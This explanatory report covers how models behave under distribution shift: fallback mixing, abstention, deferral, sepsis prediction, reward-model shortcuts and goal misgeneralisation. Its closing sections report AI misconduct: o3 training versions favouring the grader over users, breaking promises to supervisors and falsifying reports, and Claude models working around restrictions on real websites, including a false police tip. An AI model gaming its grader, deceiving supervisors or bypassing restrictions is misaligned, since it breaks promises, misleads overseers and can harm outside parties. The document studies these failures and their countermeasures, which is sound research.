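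These findings are compatible because they concern different networks and different meanings of "far". In the $x^2$ example, a far input is a larger number. A blurred photograph is unfamiliar only in its pattern. Its pixel values stay in the usual range, so they don't keep growing and push the output further along a straight line. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne add that in very high dimensions most training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes runaway outputs unlikely.

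A bounded output can still be badly wrong. Rocha and colleagues consider a drift towards a constant more dangerous in some respects than a runaway prediction, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling value.

### TrustMix

TrustMix, the method of Ziomek and colleagues, replaces this accidental default with one that developers choose. It leaves the trained model as it is and adds the following steps:

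1. Compute an out-of-distribution score $D(x)$ for the input. The default is the Mahalanobis distance of its features from those of the training data.
2. Turn the score into a weight between 0 and 1, $T(x) = 1/(1+e^{g(D(x))})$. The gate $g$ is a small network with only positive weights, so it can never fall as $D$ rises. The weight on the model therefore never rises with $D$, and it approaches zero as $D$ grows without limit.
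3. Choose a fallback distribution $p_0$. By default this is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the model's own predictions on the training data.
4. Mix the model's distribution $p_f$ with the fallback:

$$p(y\mid x) = T(x)\,p_f(y\mid x) + \big(1-T(x)\big)\,p_0(y\mid x).$$

If the model predicts a mean $\mu_f$ and variance $\sigma_f^2$, and the fallback has mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the mixture has

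$$\mu = T\mu_f + (1-T)\mu_0, \qquad \sigma^2 = T\sigma_f^2 + (1-T)\sigma_0^2 + T(1-T)(\mu_f-\mu_0)^2.$$

The last term is the extra uncertainty from the disagreement between the model and the fallback. Suppose the model's prediction has mean 10 and variance 1, and the fallback has mean 2 and variance 9.

| Weight on the model | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 7.56 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 21 |
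| 0.1 | 2.8 | 13.96 |

The variance is largest when the weight is near one half, so it falls again as the input becomes even more unusual. A user who treats high variance as a warning would see that warning weaken as the model's remaining influence on the prediction disappears. The mean can also mislead. At a weight of 0.5, the mixture has peaks near 2 and 10, but for regression TrustMix replaces it with a single normal distribution centred on 6, where the original mixture is only about a seventh as dense as it is at 10.

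Developers fit the gate on held-out data from the training distribution, with no shifted examples. This can work because some of these inputs are more unusual than others, and if the model's errors grow with $D$ among them, the gate learns to lower the weight. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual validation examples, performance under shift usually fell much more than when they removed the same number at random. The positive weights guarantee that the gate eventually closes as $D$ grows, but how soon it closes depends on the few most unusual examples. If a correlation reverses among inputs that look familiar, $D$ does not rise and the gate stays open.

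### Where TrustMix helped

The table gives the median negative log-likelihood on shifted data. This metric penalises confident errors heavily, and lower values are better. One alternative uses the same score as TrustMix but only widens the model's intervals. The other uses Monte Carlo dropout and rescales the intervals.

| Task and shift | Model alone | Score widens intervals | Dropout, rescaled | TrustMix |
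|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather at new places and times | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Ship's engine power, unusual conditions | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Age from corrupted photographs | 8.36 | 2.12 | 7.29 | 1.57 |
| Review scores on another website | 1.72 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The comparison with the widened intervals is the most informative, because both methods use the same warning but only TrustMix also changes the prediction. On the photographs, intervals meant to contain the true age 95% of the time did so 83% of the time with TrustMix, 85% with widening, and 60% with the model alone. But the widened intervals were on average about seven times as wide as TrustMix's.

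TrustMix did not improve coverage everywhere. On the weather data, its 95% intervals contained the true value in 85% of shifted cases, compared with 89% for the model alone and 93% for rescaled dropout. On the review scores, its advantage over widening was small or absent.

For classification, TrustMix mixes the logits instead of the probabilities. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, it lowered a vision transformer's expected calibration error from 0.028 to 0.021. An older network, ResNet-152, did better on corrupted pictures without TrustMix, which raised its calibration error from 0.040 to 0.069 and its negative log-likelihood from 3.49 to 3.67. On familiar pictures, TrustMix cut the network's calibration error from 0.132 to 0.017.

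A fallback can be useful even if it predicts worse than the model. On ImageNet, the default fallback predicted worse than the vision transformer at every level of $D$, yet the mixture of the two did better than either. Ziomek and colleagues also tested a mildly wrong fallback in a simulation where the target varied less at points far from the training data. Their method scored 0.71 with the default fallback and 0.66 with the correct one (lower is better), while the best other method scored 1.34, so the wrong fallback did little harm.

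A badly wrong fallback prediction could do a great deal of harm. If a car's software flags its estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead as unreliable, and substitutes the average distance from its training data, the car may keep driving towards a vehicle that has stopped.

### Abstaining and simpler models

Developers can choose a loss that makes abstention the default. Kang and colleagues considered a task with ten equally common classes, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. They trained a network to predict the reward of each action. The best predictions that ignore the input are −3.5 points for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions move towards these values under distribution shift becomes more likely to abstain. An ordinary classifier's predictions move towards the class frequencies, and it still names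 a class.

In tests, the reward predictor abstained more often as the shift grew and earned more reward than the classifier, while the two did about equally well on familiar data. The approach needs no separate detector, but it fails when the network's output does not drift toward the safer prediction, as with images altered to fool the network.

Abstaining discards the predictions that the model would have got right. It is safe only if nothing bad happens while there is no answer. A monitor that gives no output can look the same as one that has found no problem, and a simulation needs a prediction at every step.

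A simpler model can keep such a process running. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) uses a coarse physical climate model with a learned correction. The correction feeds back into the physics and can push the simulation into states unlike the training data, where it often crashes. A novelty detector switches the correction off in unfamiliar states, and the physical model continues alone. In a year-long simulation, this gave better temperature and precipitation forecasts than the physical model with no correction or with the correction always on.

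Falling back loses the correction whenever the detector raises a false alarm. A simpler model is also unsafe if it shares the fault, for example because it relies on the same broken sensor. An older or more conventional method is not automatically more robust, either. On the protein task, the decision-tree program XGBoost explained 61% of the variation among small proteins, slightly more than any of the networks, but only 27% among large ones, less than any of the networks.

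### Falling back on causes

A predictor that uses only causes looks like a natural fallback, since interventions on variables other than the target do not change how the target depends on its causes. In the earlier example with one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$, least squares has an error of 0.5 in training and 3.5 when the effect's coefficient $b$ changes from 1 to −1. The causal predictor's error is 1 in both cases, so switching to it lowers the expected error if the probability of a reversal exceeds one in six.

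A batch of unlabeled inputs would reveal this reversal, because the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ changes from 0.58 to −0.58. A single input is much less informative, because the average squared Mahalanobis distance only doubles, from 2 to 4.

Other changes can trigger the same alarm. The laxer disease definition considered earlier also shifts $X_2$, so a batch test could well flag it. Least squares does better than the causal predictor under that change, so falling back makes the predictions worse. Before they switch, developers need some idea of which mechanism has changed, and an unfamiliarity score does not tell them that.

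### Deferring to a person

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated deferral on past mammograms from 4,463 women with cancer detected at screening and 100,055 normal examinations. Working alone, the AI system found 2.6 percentage points fewer of the cancers than a radiologist did and correctly cleared 2.0 points fewer of the healthy women. When the system decided only the 63% of examinations it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, the combination found 2.6 points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women.

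The German screening programme has since used a similar arrangement at 12 sites with 119 radiologists. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software marked examinations as confidently normal or confidently suspicious and gave no prediction for the others. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review, reports that 260,739 of the 463,094 women had AI-supported readings. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, 17.6% more than in the comparison group, and recalled fewer women for further tests. These figures measure the whole system, including its warnings about suspicious images, so they do not show how much the deferral contributed.

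Deferral becomes less safe when the shift affects many cases at once. If the share of uncertain examinations rose from 37% to 74%, the radiologists' workload would double without warning. The thresholds may also need resetting at each new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system was run at 12 British sites without influencing care, a distribution shift made a new threshold necessary. A person is also a poor fallback for decisions that must be made faster than they can understand the situation.

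### A sepsis model that declines to answer

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that combines abstention with human judgement. The model compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data fit neither set, it labels the case "indeterminate". Otherwise it calculates the patient's risk of sepsis.

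COMPOSER labelled about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis indeterminate, and 8% of those from patients with it. In the median group of patients, it labelled every relevant window indeterminate for only 1.1% of those with sepsis. In intensive care at a hospital that had supplied no training data, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary network. On a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. COMPOSER also processes its inputs differently from the ordinary network, so abstention may not account for the whole reduction.

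The hospital system then began using the model in two emergency departments, where its alerts went to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average, and in more than half of their responses nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%, against an expected 11.4% without the model (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of 22 deaths.

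This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen without the launch. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison group from the same months. It did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Because the hospitals used the version that could abstain for every patient after the launch, the study cannot separate the value of abstaining from the value of the alerts.

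Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by the reason, so that missing data could prompt more laboratory tests. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction* describes a later system that adds a second assessment, by a language model, for a different group, patients whose risk scores fall in an uncertain middle range. The model weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.

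## Reward models and agents under shift

In the cases so far, the distribution shift came from outside the model, for example from a new hospital or camera. When a model's output trains or directs another system, that system can cause the shift. A language model in training writes answers unlike any its scoring model was built to evaluate, and a robot's movements determine what its camera records next.

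### Shortcuts in reward models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Where no automatic test of success exists, the score usually comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. If it gives answers $A_1$ and $A_2$ to a question $Q$ the scores $r(Q,A_1)$ and $r(Q,A_2)$, the standard formula for the preference is

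$$P(A_1 \succ A_2\mid Q) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(Q,A_1)-r(Q,A_2))}}.$$

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make the recorded preferences likely, so any feature that correlates with those preferences can raise the score. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) lists length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and demographic cues among the known shortcuts.

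A shortcut that does little harm on a fixed test set can do much more harm during training. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each correct fact and 0.1 points for each sentence. Among existing answers of similar length, the points for sentences rarely change which answer scores higher. But if a language model can add 20 sentences more easily than one more correct fact, it gains 2 points from padding and only 1 from the fact, so training pushes it towards padding. The same problem arose in the earlier insurance example, where car owners could lower their price by choosing a different colour.

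### Reward models that ignore the picture

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models for answers about pictures. They trained one model on each of three datasets of paired answers (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) and tested every model on all three. The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on held-out data from the dataset they were trained on, but 68.1% on the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID scored 47.8% on one of the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

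They then removed the pictures from both training and testing. On held-out data from the same dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, so the text alone was nearly enough to pick the preferred answer. For example, POVID's bad answers were made by inserting false details into good ones, and these details often had nothing to do with the question. A model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant details without checking them against the picture.

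Answer length was another cue. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for long answers would raise accuracy on RLHF-V and lower it on POVID. The text-only models also had other shortcuts, because they stayed accurate on subsets that balanced the lengths.

To reduce the reliance on text, Li and colleagues train a text-only reward model alongside the main one. If the two models have losses $\ell_t$ and $\ell$ on a pair of answers, the main model's loss on that pair gets the weight

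$$\frac{\ell_t}{\ell+\ell_t}.$$

With a main loss of 0.5, a pair has a weight of 0.8 if the text-only model gets it badly wrong, with a loss of 2, and 0.17 if the text-only model predicts it well, with a loss of 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs where the picture matters. Developers discard the text-only model after training.

Average accuracy over the six out-of-distribution settings rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method needs only one training dataset because it relies on the developers' knowledge that the picture should matter rather than on a comparison between domains. It does not directly protect against shortcuts within the picture.

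Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from a vision-language model. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers on two general tests, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, and on a third that checks for false claims about pictures.

| Training data of the reward model | MM-Vet, standard | MM-Vet, reweighted | LLaVA-Bench, standard | LLaVA-Bench, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 50.2 | 80.5 | 84.7 |
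| POVID | 46.7 | 47.3 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 44.5 | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No reward model | 43.4 | 43.4 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

In three of these six cases, selecting answers with a standard reward model gave worse results than using unselected answers. The reweighted models gave better results than both on all three tests.

### A causal method for text

A purely textual answer has no picture to remove. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead create pairs of answers that isolate what should affect the score. Their method, Crome, assumes a causal graph in which an answer's true quality depends on the question and a few causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Length, formatting and any number of unknown features may correlate with quality but do not determine it. Crome builds its training data in four steps:

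1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the causal attributes for each question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the preference label.
3. Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should learn to ignore the remaining differences between them.
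4. It keeps the synthetic pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and adds them to the original data.

The third step is needed because a rewrite that adds facts usually also adds length, so the second step alone could strengthen the preference for long answers. For a tie in which the scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],\qquad \sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

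It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The table shows how accurately reward models built on Gemma-2-9B choose the better of two answers on RewardBench. RRM, an earlier method, also adds artificial pairs but does not target particular attributes.

| Questions | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
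| Harder chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome had the highest average in all six combinations of base model and type of reward model, but RRM did better on the harder chat questions in three of them.

On reWordBench, which alters the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning, Crome was ahead on 21 of 23 kinds of change. It still lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its lead over RRM on the altered text therefore came from higher accuracy on the original text, and only a little from greater stability.

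Srivastava and colleagues also prove that data of this kind can identify the causal attributes' true effects even with many spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute leaves the spurious features unchanged, which they acknowledge is often untrue. The method also depends on the language model that lists the attributes. If that model treats a confident tone as accuracy, the reward model will learn the same error from the rewrites. Replacing Gemini with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, lowered the average to 85.2%, still above RRM's.

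### Causal confusion in imitation learning

An agent acts repeatedly, so its mistakes change its later inputs. A simple way to train one is imitation learning, which fits a model to predict an expert's actions from the information available at the time. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe how the model can mistake an effect of the expert's action for a cause. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

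Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments. The driver brakes ten times, for ten moments each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first moment of each braking period and the first moment after it. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is 98% accurate, and it would do as well on held-out recordings. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light starts off and turns on only after the car brakes.

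The light is an anticausal feature, like weight loss in the cancer example. Removing it would force the imitator to use the road ahead, so an imitator can do better with less information. But developers usually don't know which inputs to remove. De Haan and colleagues train a single policy that can work with different subsets of the inputs, then choose among the subsets by letting the agent act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods supply evidence missing from the recordings, in which the light and the need to brake never differ for long.

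### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills under shift but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the well-known case of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and when researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

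This failure would not show in how well the agent runs. The agent can choose its actions as confidently as before, and a level with the coin in another place looks much like any other. The failure shows only when someone counts the coins the agent collects. Coins are easy to count in a game, but it is much harder to measure whether an assistant is being honest or serving a user's interests.

Reaching the coin and reaching the right end earned identical rewards on every training level, so the rewards could not distinguish the two goals. If the coin were placed elsewhere in a fifth of the levels, an agent that always ran right and missed those coins would collect 80% of the reward, while one that looked for the coin could collect all of it. Invariant prediction likewise requires the misleading correlation to vary across its training domains.

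### What a robust agent must know

An agent that adapts well to many changes might seem certain to have understood its task. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a precise version of part of this idea. They represent a task as a causal graph containing the environment's variables, one decision and a utility, which is a number that measures how good the outcome is. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule. The theorem makes these main assumptions:

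- The decision affects the utility directly and does not change the environment first. Labelling a scan satisfies this condition, but moving a robot does not.
- The best decision rule depends on the distribution of the environment, so a shift can require a change of behaviour.
- The agent receives a description of each shift and must respond without retraining. An agent that can cope without the description also qualifies, since it could simply ignore it.
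- The agent's regret stays below a bound $\delta$ for every local intervention on the environment's variables and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to 1 or adding 10 to it.

For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions under the different shifts contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. When $\delta=0$, the reconstructed graph and probabilities are exact. For small $\delta$, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. The exceptions are tasks that involve an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

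The proof uses the agent's choices to measure a causal effect. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 point for guessing $Y$ correctly without observing either variable. We want to find $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$, whose true value is 0.8. We tell the agent that a random device will set $X$ to 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise set $Y$ to 0. The probability that $Y=1$ is then $0.8q$, so an optimal agent guesses 1 only when $0.8q$ exceeds 0.5.

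As we raise $q$ from zero, the guess switches at $q=0.625$, and dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives the unknown probability, 0.8. Repeating this with $X$ set to 0 gives $P(Y=1\mid do(X=0))$. If the two probabilities differ, $X$ has a causal effect on $Y$. If we allow the agent a regret of 0.05, its guess could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, which would put our estimate between 0.76 and 0.84. The full proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole graph.

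The theorem also limits what adaptation methods can do. Two variables can have the same joint distribution whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, but the right response to an intervention depends on which causes which. An algorithm with data from only one domain generally cannot determine the causal direction, so it cannot guarantee low regret under both covariate and label shift without further assumptions.

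Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decision rule contains the same information as a causal model. Its network need not contain anything that looks like a graph. The result requires robustness to interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, which is far more than any benchmark checks. Richens and Everitt expect agents that withstand fewer shifts to have partial causal knowledge. They consider only decisions that do not change the environment, which excludes most agents that act over many steps, but *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper entitled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

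The theorem takes the agent's utility as given, so it applies whether or not the agent has the goal its developers intended. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. Greater robustness can therefore make an agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a system that knows how diseases cause symptoms could use that knowledge to help patients or to maximise a hospital's income.

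### What varied training favours

Invariance training relies on varied domains to expose features that work only in some of them. But for an agent, the most reliable way to get reward in every domain may be to do whatever the grader, the program or model that assigns the reward, scores highly. The table adds a faulty grader to the coin example.

| Strategy | Coin at the right end | Coin elsewhere | Coin elsewhere, but the grader rewards reaching the right end |
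|---|---|---|---|
| Run right | Reward | No reward | Reward |
| Find the coin | Reward | Reward | No reward |
| Do whatever the grader rewards | Reward | Reward | Reward |

Moving the coin exposes the first strategy, but no training level can penalise the third as long as the agent judges the grader correctly. The third strategy earns the same reward as the intended one if the grader is always right, and more if the grader is sometimes wrong. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that adding more varied training may not remove reward-seeking, by which they mean behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards.

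They measured it by changing those beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. A model that follows the grader should use double quotation marks after training on the first set and single ones after training on the second. The conflict between grader and users matters because a helpful model that was told only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

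The researchers applied this test at four points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices in conflicts among those other three changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later models had not simply become better at learning from documents.

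An honesty test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference from the grader.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
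| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Reward-seeking rose clearly on two of the four main coding tests, but results on the other two were mixed. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on a model they had trained to please users, the model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this mainly to weaknesses in how they trained that model. Even if the method has a constant bias, that would not explain why the effect grew during o3's training.

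The effect may also be specific to certain models or training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This could happen because variety limits how often training reinforces tricks specific to one environment. If 1,000 successful attempts come from a single environment, all 1,000 can reinforce such a trick. If they are spread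 evenly over 100 environments, only ten can reinforce each trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce a general strategy.

The same argument applies to good traits that earn reward everywhere. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, describe an OpenAI study that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. This training also improved results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on other models. However, good scores on such tests could come from either the traits themselves or reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model that recognises a test of honesty would also behave honestly in it.

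Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that such motivations will arise. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, which explicitly permits an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not learn it as a way of defying instructions. Højmark and colleagues call it only a partial remedy.

### Stopping as graceful failure

A classifier can fail gracefully by declining to answer. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to stop, leave things in a safe state and report that it could not finish. Fallback distributions are little help, because an average of past actions may make no sense in the current situation. Stopping also needs care if the agent has already acted, since a half-completed database change can be worse than either finishing it or never starting.

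An agent that stops only when its confidence is low may still violate its instructions, because it can be confident that a forbidden route will complete the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

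In one of these failures, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct requires its models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and to accept being shut down, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

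Training that rewards only finished tasks works against such a rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this as selection among copies of an agent that all face the same situation at once. Suppose a situation rewards finishing with probability $p$ and stopping otherwise, and only copies that take the rewarded action survive to be copied again. If a share $f$ of the copies finishes, the long-run growth rate is, up to a constant,

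$$p\log f+(1-p)\log(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f=p$. If people reward finishing 70% of the time, selection favours a population that finishes 70% of the time. In a test environment that always rewards finishing, $p=1$ and selection favours agents that never stop.

Rewarding an agent for honest failure makes forbidden workarounds easier to deter. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and the grader catches a workaround 10% of the time. If stopping earns nothing, a workaround scores better on average than stopping unless the penalty for being caught exceeds 9 points. If stopping earns 0.5 points, a penalty above 4 is enough. But the agent then also scores better by stopping whenever its chance of finishing honestly is below 50%, so a large reward for stopping makes it give up on difficult tasks it might have completed.

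In the promise-breaking test, the late version of o3 kept its promise in 91% of cases when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but in only 13% when it had learned the opposite. An agent with this disposition, if taught to stop in this way, could do so reliably in training and still work around restrictions where it expects no one to check.

Limits outside the agent do not depend on its motives. After its investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An agent that cannot get around this block cannot reach real websites, whatever goal it has learned. However, these evaluations no longer show how the agent behaves on the live internet.
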